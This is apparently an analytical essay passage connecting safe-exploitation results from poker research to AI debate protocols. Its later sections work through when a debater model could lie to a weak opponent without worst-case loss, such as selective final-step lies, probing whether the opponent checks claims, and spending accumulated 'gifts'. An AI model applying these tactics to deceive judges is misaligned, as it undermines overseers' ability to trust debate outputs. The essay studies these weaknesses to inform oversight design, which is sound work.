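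Some games don't allow such a favorable trade. In matching pennies, any extra gain against a predictable opponent adds equally to the possible loss. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) gives an exact version of this limit by comparing a player's payoff with what a best response to the true opponent would have earned. If the player falls short by at most 1 − λ when its belief is right, it must fall short by at least 1 + λ in the worst case when its belief is wrong. Playing a best response to the belief with probability λ, and the minimax strategy otherwise, achieves this limit.

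Restricted Nash response was designed for two-player zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, using a separate probability for each opponent.

### Adjusting during a hand

With restricted Nash response, the player must solve the whole game again whenever its opponent model changes. The search method of Liu and colleagues avoids this by starting from a precomputed strategy and recalculating only the rest of the current hand. It gives each possible continuation two scores. The first is the average improvement over the precomputed strategy if the opponent's cards follow the estimated probabilities, and the second is the improvement against whichever cards would make it smallest. The search maximises α times the first score plus (1 − α) times the second, so a higher α means more exploitation.

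Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting exploitability. If the precomputed strategy is imperfect by an amount Δ, searching adds at most

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α),

where τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a set of cards and its equilibrium probability. With α = 0 the bound is 2Δ, the same as for an earlier search method that doesn't exploit. With τ = 0.5 and α = 0.25 it doubles to 4Δ. If the player estimates that its opponent holds some cards three times as often as at equilibrium, τ is at least 2, and the bound no longer applies once α reaches 0.2. The guarantee therefore covers less exploitation when the opponent seems further from equilibrium, although such an opponent may offer the most to gain.

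The method significantly outperformed equilibrium play against flawed opponents and kept exploitability low, both in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, and in the larger Flop Hold'em Poker. It was also more robust to errors in the opponent model than a search-based version of restricted Nash response.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* argues that the method of Liu and colleagues doesn't always guarantee safety or increase profits. It instead proposes adaptation safety, which requires a player to be no more exploitable than it would have been without trying to exploit anyone. But a player with a poor baseline strategy can meet this requirement and still lose heavily. In several poker games, the paper's search method, OX-Search, was less exploitable and gained more than earlier methods.

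### Checking a response before playing it

All of these methods require an opponent model, which is difficult to build from a limited number of hands. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a statistical test for mistakes and a check on each new strategy before the player uses it. The experiments mainly used Leduc hold'em, which has six cards in three ranks, one private card per player, one shared card and two betting rounds. A player can face 288 decision situations that they can tell apart.

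With an exact opponent model, restricted responses achieved much of the best response's gain against some opponents while being far less exploitable. Against an opponent that called far too often, a response with p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent closer to equilibrium, a player with low exploitability could gain almost nothing.

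A real player has to learn the model as it plays, so Li and Huang use the following procedure:

1. The player sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, by the strength of its cards and whether it faces a raise, and counts its actions in each group.
2. It treats a frequency as a mistake only if the whole confidence interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the player checks them, and under the test's assumptions the probability of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%.
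3. It builds a cautious model from the smallest deviations that the intervals allow.
4. It computes restricted responses to this model, trying higher values of p in small steps.
5. For each response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win. It plays the response only if the expected loss is within a fixed budget.

The last step protects the player even if the model is wrong, because the calculation considers every possible opponent, not just the modelled one.

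Li and Huang ran matches of 800 hands with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Twelve of the 24 opponents made one or two isolated blunders, and the other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. For comparison, a player using a binary rule tried out suspected weaknesses in 10% of hands and switched to a full best response only after its winnings confirmed them. These are the average gains over the game's value in the last fifth of the match:

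| Player | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary rule | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Best response to the model in half of hands | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Method of Li and Huang | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

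The method earned 6.2 times as much as the binary rule, but the binary rule earned very little. The method captured about 18% of the gain possible with a best response to the opponent's true strategy. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 did nearly as well and happened to stay within budget. In a smaller comparison with p fixed at 0.7, exploitability rose to 0.248, well over the budget. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restricted responses, while the check keeps the player within budget.

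Playing a best response in half of all hands was much riskier for about the same gain. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, many of the player's options are almost equally good. A player using a best response always chooses the one that looks slightly better, and so becomes predictable. In the tests with exact models, the best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy, with an exploitability of 3.01.

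The method also limited losses to an opponent who pretended to be weak by making obvious mistakes, then switched to a best response to the player's strategy. A player with the same statistical test but no budget lost 1.25 chips per hand on average, while the budgeted player lost 0.009. Across three games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents and found no violation of the guarantee beyond a small numerical tolerance.

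Small mistakes took many hands to confirm. If an opponent took an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the player needed about a thousand observations to establish the difference, but 800 hands provided only 40 to 155 observations per group. With a different type of confidence interval, the player acted against 1 of the 12 slightly flawed opponents in matches of 800 hands, 5 in matches of 2,400 and 7 in matches of 5,000.

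Large mistakes could also go unnoticed if they occurred in rare situations. In a version of Leduc with five ranks, three opponents had blunders that a best response could have exploited for at least 1.30 chips per hand. The player gained nothing from any of these opponents in 800 hands, because equilibrium play seldom led to the situations in which they blundered.

This guarantee is weaker than strict safety. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, even if the opponent has never made a mistake.

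### Learning about hidden cards

Opponents who fold without showing their cards are also harder to model. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* proves that estimates based on shown cards can stay wrong no matter how many hands the player observes.

Suppose the player bets in 1,000 hands, and the opponent has strong cards in half of them and weak cards in the other half. The opponent calls with 300 of its strong hands and 100 of its weak ones, and folds the rest. If every call leads to a showdown, the player sees the opponent's cards only in the 400 hands where the opponent called. A player who used only those hands would estimate that the opponent never folds.

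The player can correct this by subtraction. It knows that about 500 hands were strong and saw 300 of them, so the opponent must have folded about 200. But this works only if every call leads to a showdown, because the count misses the opponent's calls in hands where either player folds later. The proposed solution is a probe, a strategy that avoids folding and keeps the hand going until the cards are shown. Probes must stay within the same fixed allowance as the player's other strategies.

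Without seeing the cards, the player could not distinguish this opponent from one that calls with 100 strong hands and 300 weak ones, because both call 400 times and fold 600 times. But the first opponent usually has strong cards when it calls and the second usually has weak ones, so the player should respond to them differently.

Probing safely can take many hands. The number needed is inversely proportional to how often a safe probe reveals the relevant cards, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many hands. If the starting strategy never reaches the situation being probed, halving a small allowance doubles the number of hands.

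The main experiment used a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, with 1,000,000 hands and an allowance of 0.5 antes per hand. Against one opponent, which folded too often in the final round, the player could use public actions alone to guarantee a gain of 0.485 over its starting strategy's worst case, with 90% confidence. When it used 80% of the hands for probes, the guaranteed gain rose to 0.692. Its true expected gain rose from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 possible with that allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, probing raised the guaranteed gain from 0.174 to 0.271.

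A second experiment used an opponent that looked like an equilibrium player in its public actions but folded and called with the wrong cards. From public actions alone, the player could guarantee only its starting payoff of −0.065. Data from revealed cards raised this to 0.684 with 100,000 hands and 0.794 with ten million, out of a possible 0.815.

These gains depend on an opponent that doesn't change while the player is learning, although the limit on losses holds even if it does.

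### Why these results may not carry over to debate

In all of these experiments, the player starts with a strategy whose worst case it can calculate. A debater may know the value of the game, which is 0 when each debate is held in both orders, but not know any strategy that guarantees this value. Debate researchers are trying to find out whether honest play, the obvious candidate, wins at least half the time against every opponent. The answer depends on the judge and the question.

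A debater also has no practical way to calculate the worst case of a new strategy. Li and Huang could calculate a perfect opponent's reply in about 3 milliseconds for Leduc poker, which has 288 decision situations, but they left full-size poker to future work. In a debate, the opponent can reply with any text, so nobody can check every reply. Training opponents to attack the strategy can reveal some of its weaknesses, but a stronger opponent may find others.

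Repetition may be easier to provide, because training can include many thousands of debates. But the opponent often changes during training, and a debater may have to combine observations from very different questions. An honest debater will also find it hard to learn how often its opponent catches lies. It has to learn this from debates in which others lied, or tell some lies itself as a test.

A debater that can't calculate its worst case can still exploit weak opponents. In Leduc poker, the player that used a best response in half of all hands could have lost badly to a perfect opponent, but it earned slightly more than the player that checked every strategy. A debater rewarded only for beating its training opponents could likewise learn to lie to weak ones, with no guarantee of how it would do against stronger ones.

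## A worked model of which lies are safe in debate

A small model shows which of an opponent's weaknesses would let a debater lie safely. Its win probabilities are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured them in real debates.

The debater either argues honestly (H) or lies (L), and the opponent plays in one of three ways. A careful opponent (S) is honest and checks the debater's claims. A negligent opponent (N) is also honest but hardly checks anything. A clumsy opponent (C) tells lies that are easy to expose. These are the debater's chances of winning:

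| Debater | Against careful (S) | Against negligent (N) | Against clumsy (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (H) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lies (L) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An honest debater does equally well against the careful and the negligent opponent, because it tells no lies for them to catch. When both sides lie, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose a lie wins 90% of the time if nobody exposes it and always loses otherwise. The careful opponent then catches 8/9 of lies, and the negligent one catches 1/9.

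If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected payoff is the probability of winning. A debater that lies with probability q wins with probability 0.5 − 0.4q against the careful opponent, 0.5 + 0.3q against the negligent one and 0.9 − 0.4q against the clumsy one. The careful opponent is always the worst case, and the debater does best against it by never lying. The value of the game is therefore 0.5, and only complete honesty guarantees it. Lying with probability q has an exploitability of 0.4q.

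The opponent has more freedom. If it never lies and is careful in at least three debates out of seven, lying wins the debater at most 3/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.8 = 0.5. The opponent can therefore neglect its checking in more than half of all debates and still play an equilibrium strategy.

### Clumsy lies are gifts, but poor checking is not

Honest play is the debater's only minimax strategy here. It beats the clumsy opponent 90% of the time, so each clumsy lie is a gift of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

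The negligent opponent holds an honest debater to 0.5, just as the careful opponent does, so negligence is a best response to honesty and gives the debater no gift. But a debater that knew its opponent was negligent could win 80% of its debates by lying.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's theorem therefore implies that a debater can never safely lie to an opponent who is weak only at catching lies. Honest play scores 0.5 per debate against such an opponent, so the debater never builds up a surplus to cover the 0.4 it would lose if it lied and the opponent checked carefully.

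An honest debater also can't learn from the verdicts whether its opponent checks, even after a thousand debates, because it wins half of them against either opponent. The transcripts might contain hints, such as the opponent asking few questions or missing an honest mistake that the debater notices afterwards. Such hints can help the debater decide whether a lie would work, but they don't offset the loss it risks by lying.

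This result depends on careful and negligent opponents doing equally well against honest play, because poor checking is a gift only to the extent that it lowers the opponent's win rate against honest debaters. In practice, an opponent that misses lies will probably miss honest mistakes too. If this raised an honest debater's win rate against the negligent opponent from 0.5 to 0.55, negligence would be a gift worth 0.05 per debate, and eight debates against such an opponent would make one lie safe.

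Because careful and negligent play do equally well against an honest debater, an opponent facing one also gains nothing by checking. Irving and colleagues worried about a training cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and point out flaws, then forget how to point out flaws, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the model, training against an honest debater would not correct an opponent's drift from careful to negligent play, because the opponent's win rate would stay the same. The debater would do better by lying once the opponent was careful in fewer than three out of seven debates.

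### Spending a gift

Suppose the debater learns after each debate which way the opponent played. It adds its expected payoff minus 0.5 to its accumulated gifts, k, and may lie with any probability whose exploitability is at most k. A short series might go like this:

| Debate | k before | Debater | Opponent | Chance of winning | k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Honest | Clumsy | 0.9 | 0.4 |
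| 2 | 0.4 | Lies | Negligent | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Lies | Careful | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Lies with probability 0.75 | Careful | 0.2 | 0 |

The opponent's clumsy lie in the first debate raises k just enough for the debater to safely tell one lie of its own. The debater lies in the second debate, but its opponent is negligent, so k rises instead of falling. An opponent checks its next lie carefully, which lowers k by 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is too little for a certain lie, but it allows the debater to lie with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The opponent is careful this time too, so k falls to 0 and the debater has to be honest until it receives another gift.

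The chances of winning add up to 2.0 over the four debates, exactly the guaranteed minimum of 4 × 0.5. An honest debater would have expected 2.4 wins against the same opponents, so by lying the debater lost all of the 0.4 extra expected wins that the clumsy opponent had given it.

Each clumsy lie by the opponent lets the debater safely tell exactly one lie of its own, because the gift and the worst-case loss from lying are both 0.4. If honest play won only 70% of debates against the clumsy opponent, the debater would need two clumsy lies before it could safely tell one. Lying against a negligent opponent adds 0.3 to k. Lying against a clumsy opponent adds nothing, because the debater wins only half the time and misses the gift it would have collected by playing honestly.

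As in rock-paper-scissors, a debater that accepts even a very small expected loss doesn't need a gift before it can lie. If it is willing to lose an expected 0.01 wins over the series, it can lie with probability 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%, in the first debate. If the opponent is negligent, the allowance grows by 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075, or 75%. If the debater risks its whole allowance every time and the opponent is negligent in the first seven debates, the allowance reaches 0.50, more than the 0.4 needed to lie with certainty in the eighth. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only debaters that accept no expected loss.

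### When the debater sees only verdicts

The update rule requires information about how the opponent played. McCracken and Bowling assume that the player can observe the opponent's actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a debater may see only who won. If it lied and won, the opponent may have been negligent, or careful but missed the lie. If the debater thought negligent and careful opponents equally likely beforehand, one successful lie raises the probability of negligence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 8/9. That is good evidence of negligence, but a safe strategy has to guarantee its minimum payoff even when such evidence is misleading.

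If the debater sees only the verdicts, complete honesty is the only safe strategy. Suppose the opponent is careful in every debate. An honest debater then wins each debate with probability one half, so any sequence of wins and losses can occur. If the debater plans to lie after some particular sequence, it will sometimes lie to this careful opponent. Each such lie lowers its expected score in that debate by 0.4, and the opponent has given it nothing to offset the loss. The debater's expected total is therefore below half the number of debates. Even twenty wins in a row don't prove that the opponent is clumsy, because an honest debater also beats a careful opponent twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

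Jeary and Turrini's method for hidden information assumes the worst about whatever the player can't see, and it leads to the same result. Any verdict could have come from a debate with a careful opponent, so an honest win adds nothing to k, and a lie always subtracts 0.4, even if it wins.

The debater often knows the subject well, so reading the transcripts would help it recognise clumsy lies. But it still couldn't tell negligence from a careful opponent's occasional oversight. If it recognises clumsy lies with certainty, each one offsets the average loss from telling one lie of its own against an opponent that is careful from then on.

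The debater can do better by using its successes as evidence. After a clumsy lie, it could start lying with probability 0.9 and, if it starts, continue until it loses a debate. Against a careful opponent, a run of lies lasts 1/0.9 debates on average, so the expected number of lies is one and the expected loss is 0.4 wins. Against a negligent opponent, a run lasts five debates on average, so the expected number of lies is 4.5 and the expected gain is 1.35 wins. No other behavior by the opponent reduces the debater's expected wins more than careful play throughout, so this plan is safe.

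Even without a gift, a debater rewarded for its total number of wins could benefit from testing its opponent. Suppose it lies in the first five of 1,000 debates and continues lying if at least three of those lies succeed. At least three succeed 94% of the time against a negligent opponent but only 0.9% of the time against a careful one. If the opponent never changes, the debater gains about 283 wins on average against a negligent opponent and loses about 5 against a careful one. This plan isn't safe, but it would appeal even to a debater that believed only one opponent in twenty was negligent.

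The risk comes from opponents that change. A debater that never reconsidered would lose up to 398 wins against an opponent that was negligent for the five tests and careful afterwards. The debater could avoid most of this by returning to honesty after a few losses.

### How much honesty would already win

The incentive to lie also depends on how well honest play would do in the position at hand. Suppose honesty wins with probability h, an unexposed lie wins with probability w, and an exposed lie always loses. At a catch rate of c, lying wins with probability (1 − c)w, so it beats honesty when

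c < 1 − h/w.

With w = 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Chance of winning honestly | Lying wins more if the catch rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 94% |

A debater that is certain to win honestly cannot improve its chances by lying, however weak its opponent. In the prime-counting game, for example, Alice always wins if she gives true counts. Lying to a Bob who picks halves by coin toss would fail only about once in a million debates, but that still slightly lowers her chance of winning. A debater in her position would therefore have a reason to lie only if it had some aim besides winning.

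The payoff table describes an even contest, in which the debater can gain or lose. Lying gains the debater 0.3 against a negligent opponent and loses 0.4 against a careful or clumsy one, so it raises the debater's average payoff only if the opponent is negligent in more than four out of seven debates.

A debater with a losing answer has little to lose. Nobody in the original game has to defend a falsehood, but a debater can still end up with a losing answer if it makes an honest mistake in its opening answer or if the judge firmly believes something false. The rules keep debates short by making a debater lose if it changes its answer, which also discourages it from correcting a mistake. In the vacation debate of Irving and colleagues, Alice might abandon Alaska after Bob proposes Bali and say that the answer is really Hawaii. They say Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient reply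 to Alaska.

Suppose honesty would win only 5% of the time from such a position. If a lie won 10% of the time even against a careful opponent, it would be the better choice against everyone, and the debater could tell it safely without a gift. If the lie won only 2% of the time against a careful opponent, the debater would risk 0.03 by telling it. The gift from a single clumsy lie could offset the risk of thirteen such lies.

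Irving and colleagues compare this situation with Go. A player who is behind may start a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of winning. This makes sense because only winning counts, not the margin. Similarly, a losing debater might look for subtle arguments that have some chance of proving important, which would be useful, but it might also lie.

They suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1, with Bob receiving the opposite score. A debater would then have a reason to keep a loss small. Suppose a debater who stays honest is sure to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2. A lie would score 0.2 if it went unexposed and −0.9 if the opponent exposed it. When only winning counts, any chance of success makes the lie worthwhile. With graded scores, the lie averages 0.2(1 − c) − 0.9c, where c is the probability that the opponent exposes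 it. This is better than −0.2 only if c is below about 36%.

Graded scores would therefore deter desperate lies against competent opponents but not against very weak ones. They penalise gambles that lower the average result, but lying to a weak opponent can raise it. At a catch rate of 10%, the lie would earn 0.09 on average, turning an expected loss into an expected gain. Graded scores also require finer judgments, and Irving and colleagues say elsewhere that it is unclear how to ask human judges for smooth scores.

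Irving and colleagues also consider using a different agent for every step of the debate. The agent making the seventh statement then has no reason to defend a lie or an honest mistake in the second. But the judge would have to assess individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without being able to tell which moves were mistakes.

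### Gifts within one debate

A debate has several turns, so an opponent can also give a gift early on that the debater uses later in the same debate. Research on poker treats these situations separately. Jeary and Turrini distinguish safety over repeated games from safety within a single game, which Liu and colleagues' search method addresses. Li and Huang likewise change their player's strategy only between hands.

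Suppose the debater exposes a clumsy lie in the second turn, and finishing honestly would now win 90% of the time whatever the opponent did next. The debater could instead add a false claim to make its case look stronger. This would win 97% of the time if the opponent failed to check the claim and 60% if it checked. Since even 60% is more than the 50% guaranteed at the start, the lie is safe within this one debate.

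The lie is also a poor use of the gift. The debater would gain at most 0.07 and risk 0.30, so lying would be worthwhile only if the opponent failed to check more than 81% of the time, compared with 57% in the even contest. If the debater will meet the same opponent again, it can finish honestly and carry the whole 0.4 into the next debate, where a successful lie would gain 0.3. If it lies now, it will carry forward only 0.1 in the worst case. A gift within a debate is therefore available mainly when the debater is already ahead and has little use for it.

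A lie told early in a debate also remains a risk until the debate ends. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, the opponent need only point out a flaw in one of the debater's arguments, and the judge can punish misleading statements even when this leaves the original question unanswered. An opponent that missed a lie in the first turn may still expose it in the fifth. The debater therefore can't treat an unchallenged lie as a gain that it can safely risk later in the same debate.

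### Does remembering past debates change optimal play?

A debater needs memory to spend gifts from earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argue, under the heading "Long term state", that memory doesn't change optimal play, because any equilibrium of the repeated zero-sum game "is weakly dominated by a strategy which treats each game as separate".

Memory doesn't change the total a debater can guarantee. The debater can secure 0.5 per debate by always being honest, and a careful opponent can stop it from getting more. Treating each debate separately is also an equilibrium. *Repeated Games* proves that if the players use an equilibrium of the single game in every round, regardless of what happened before, they are in equilibrium in the repeated game. This remains true from any point in the series onward.

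The claim about weak dominance is stronger. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Consider a plan for two debates in which the debater is honest in the first and lies in the second only if the opponent lied clumsily in the first. These are its expected wins:

| Opponent's play in the two debates | Plan with memory | Always honest |
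|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clumsy, negligent | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Clumsy, careful | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Clumsy, clumsy | 1.4 | 1.8 |

If the opponent isn't clumsy in the first debate, the plan is the same as complete honesty and earns at least 1.0. The plan therefore guarantees the value of the two debates, which makes it an equilibrium strategy of the repeated game. To weakly dominate the plan, a strategy that treats the debates separately would have to earn at least 1.0 against two careful opponents, so it could never lie. But complete honesty earns only 1.4 against an opponent that is clumsy in the first debate and negligent in the second, while the plan earns 1.7. No strategy that treats the debates separately weakly dominates the plan, so the claim is false in this model if taken literally.

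The plan with memory doesn't dominate honesty either. It wins more only if the opponent is negligent after having been clumsy, and wins less if the opponent is careful or clumsy again. Remembering the opponent's clumsy lie makes it safe to gamble, but the debater still needs a reason to expect the gamble to succeed. The clumsy lie is only weak evidence that it will, since an opponent who lies badly may still check well.

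Irving and colleagues may have meant their remark only for optimal opponents, in which case its conclusion about optimal play holds. An Alignment Forum post, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, argues for this conclusion by assuming that player A believes player B knows what each strategy would earn and chooses accordingly. If B were giving A more than the value of the game, B would know that its own minimax strategy was better and would switch. A therefore can't expect more than the value from any strategy, so A's minimax strategy is at least as good as any other. The argument depends on what A believes about B, and a debater that has just seen its opponent tell a clumsy lie has evidence that the opponent doesn't choose this way.

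Two debaters that both follow safe plans never lie to each other in the model, because each waits for a gift that the other doesn't give. Their accumulated gifts, counted from the same starting point, always add up to zero, so at most one of them can lie safely at any time. If the other checks carefully, the liar gives the gift back. The possibility of safe lying is therefore compatible with the honest behavior at equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for, though it matters when one debater makes mistakes.

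Memory can change optimal play even against a perfect opponent if the overall payoff isn't just the sum of the results of separate debates. In *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, Sørensen studies players who repeat a game until one of them runs out of money. The best strategy may then depend on how much each player has won or lost so far.

Something similar could happen with graded debate scores. Suppose developers total two models' scores over a series of debates and keep only the model with the higher total. A model that is 0.5 points behind before the last debate gains nothing from a score of 0.2. It would do better with a lie that has a 30% chance of scoring 0.6, even if exposure would mean a score of −0.9. Graded scores would remove the reason to gamble when behind in a single debate, but this selection rule would bring it back.

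## What proofs about debate protocols promise against weak opponents

The win probabilities in the worked model were made up, but for some debate protocols researchers have proved how often an honest debater wins. Most of these proofs show that honesty does well even in the worst case, against a perfect opponent. Depending on the protocol, a debater might still win more often by lying against a weak opponent.

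### Proofs that assume optimal play

Irving and colleagues proved the first result by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. They showed that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a turn limit if both sides play perfectly. A fast judge working alone could solve only easy problems. With a single AI system supplying evidence, it could also solve problems whose answers have short proofs.

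In this game nothing is hidden and there are no draws, so one side always has a winning strategy, which gives it a winning reply to whatever the other says. That side is Alice if her claim is true and Bob if it is false. But finding Bob's winning replies may take more computation than any real system has. If Bob misses one, he can lose to a false claim, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens.

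In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every Nash equilibrium, so their definition assumes optimal play. In their simplest example, feature debate, the world is a long list of numbers. The debaters take turns revealing some of them, and the judge estimates the answer from those. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never misstate a number, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it and penalise the liar. This makes lying suboptimal only if the opponent does point it out.

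Debaters in this game can still give false answers. Suppose the question asks for the average of a list of two numbers, and the judge considers each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The numbers are actually 1 and 0, so the correct answer is 0.5. Each debater gives an answer and may reveal two numbers from the list. A debater's score is the distance between the judge's final estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that estimate and the debater's own answer.

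A debater who answers 0.5 and reveals both numbers can't score below 0. If the opponent also answers 0.5 but reveals only irrelevant numbers, the debater could answer 0.75 and reveal only the 1. The judge would assume 0.5 for the missing number and estimate 0.75, giving the debater a score of 0.25. If the opponent had revealed the 0, the debater would have scored −0.25. A false answer is a best response to this opponent, even though the debate is truth-promoting.

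### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result places no limit on how much computation the honest debater needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs to consult humans about only a small part of the argument.

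Proofs about debate protocols guarantee completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if a claim is true, an honest debater defending it wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest opponent can keep the defender's chance of winning to at most s, whatever the defender does. The protocol must have c above one half and s below it. Both guarantees describe what an honest debater can secure in the worst case, much as a safe strategy guarantees a minimum payoff, so they don't show that honesty is a best response to every opponent.

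In the simplest of these protocols, Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest Alice with a true claim always wins, so c is 1 and she has no reason to lie. If her claim is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by rerunning the computation, so s is 0. But if Bob names a step without checking it, he may pick a correct one, and Alice then wins with a false claim.

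A second protocol allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice has to collect studies, exclude those with clear flaws and run a statistical analysis. At each step the following happens:

1. Alice reports the probability that the result is yes. If the step is to decide whether a study has a clear flaw, this is the probability that a human would say it has.
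2. Alice and Bob generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to turn the probability into an actual yes or no.
3. Bob may object to Alice's report. The debate then ends, and the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice loses if her report was too far off and wins otherwise.

If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict, and Alice wins if it is yes.

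A claim counts as true here if carrying out the plan with real human answers would end in yes more than two thirds of the time, and as false if it would end in yes less than one third of the time. Estimation errors put the honest side at a slight disadvantage, so the proved guarantees are c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. (Holland and colleagues restate c as 2/3, which is higher than the proved value.) The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K, a measure of how strongly the final result reacts to small shifts in human opinion. With the published constants, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers even when K = 1.

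If Bob never objects, Alice can report a probability of 1 at the last step, which makes the verdict yes every time, whether or not her claim is true. An honest Alice whose plan ends in yes 70% of the time would win about 70% of these debates. The guarantee of 3/5 still holds, but honesty is not her best response.

She can also exploit Bob without any risk. Suppose she reports honestly until the last step. If the result there is yes, she has won. If the analysis shows that caffeine doesn't help, she reports that it does. Honesty would lose at this point against a competent Bob, so she loses nothing if he exposes the lie, and she wins if he misses it. These are her chances of winning if her other reports are exact and Bob never objects to a correct one:

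| Alice's plan | Bob catches every false report | Bob catches half | Bob never objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim (70% yes), always honest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| True claim, lies only at the end if losing | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| False claim (20% yes), always honest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False claim, lies only at the end if losing | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The selective lie is as safe for Alice as complete honesty, even without earlier gifts from Bob, because both plans have the same worst case. A Bob who wants to hurt an honest Alice lets her reports stand when the result is no, and a Bob who wants to hurt the selective liar objects to the final lie. Either way, she loses exactly the debates in which the result is no.

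In this protocol, chance sometimes puts an honest debater in a position that is already lost, where lying can't worsen the result, whereas in the worked model's payoff table an honest debater always had something to lose by lying. Even if the judge checked the last step itself, Alice could falsify an earlier one as soon as the remaining steps could only lead to "no".

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the incentive to lie when the claim is true. An honest debater who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time, so lying could add little. If the claim is false, repetition increases the incentive to lie, because honest reports would almost always lose and lies to a Bob who never objects would always win.

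Brown-Cohen and colleagues also express their guarantee as the value of a game. The debater arguing for the correct answer can always secure a larger expected payoff than its opponent, which they see as justifying training by self-play. This result assumes the honest debater plays well, and it doesn't show whether a debater whose opponent has stopped checking would do better by being honest or by lying. That gap would matter after training too, because they propose to keep running debates then without human feedback, and to trust the output of one debater, Alice, unless the other, Bob, points out a flaw.

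### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument that a human could check in full. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain how and why every part works. A recursive debate takes less work because Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they continue with only that one, as in the prime-counting game. But a dishonest Alice may be able to split a claim so that nobody can tell which part is false, which debate researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

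Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know she is wrong about some range. But no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so Bob can only guess which range to dispute. Every practical opponent is weak in such debates, however well trained.

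Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, lets Bob express this uncertainty. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or no, and Alice earns a small answer reward if her answer matches it.
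2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different figure from his earlier one, Alice gains if she predicted the right direction and loses if she predicted the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes rise in each round, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

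If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among 100 and neither debater can find it, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, he is probably off by only 1%, so she gains almost nothing. In the original recursive debate, Bob would have had to pick the false one to win.

This protection makes some honest arguments fail, because Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. The completeness proof therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose parts she can answer, she earns at least the full answer reward on average against every Bob, on nearly all questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in 2026,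 after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

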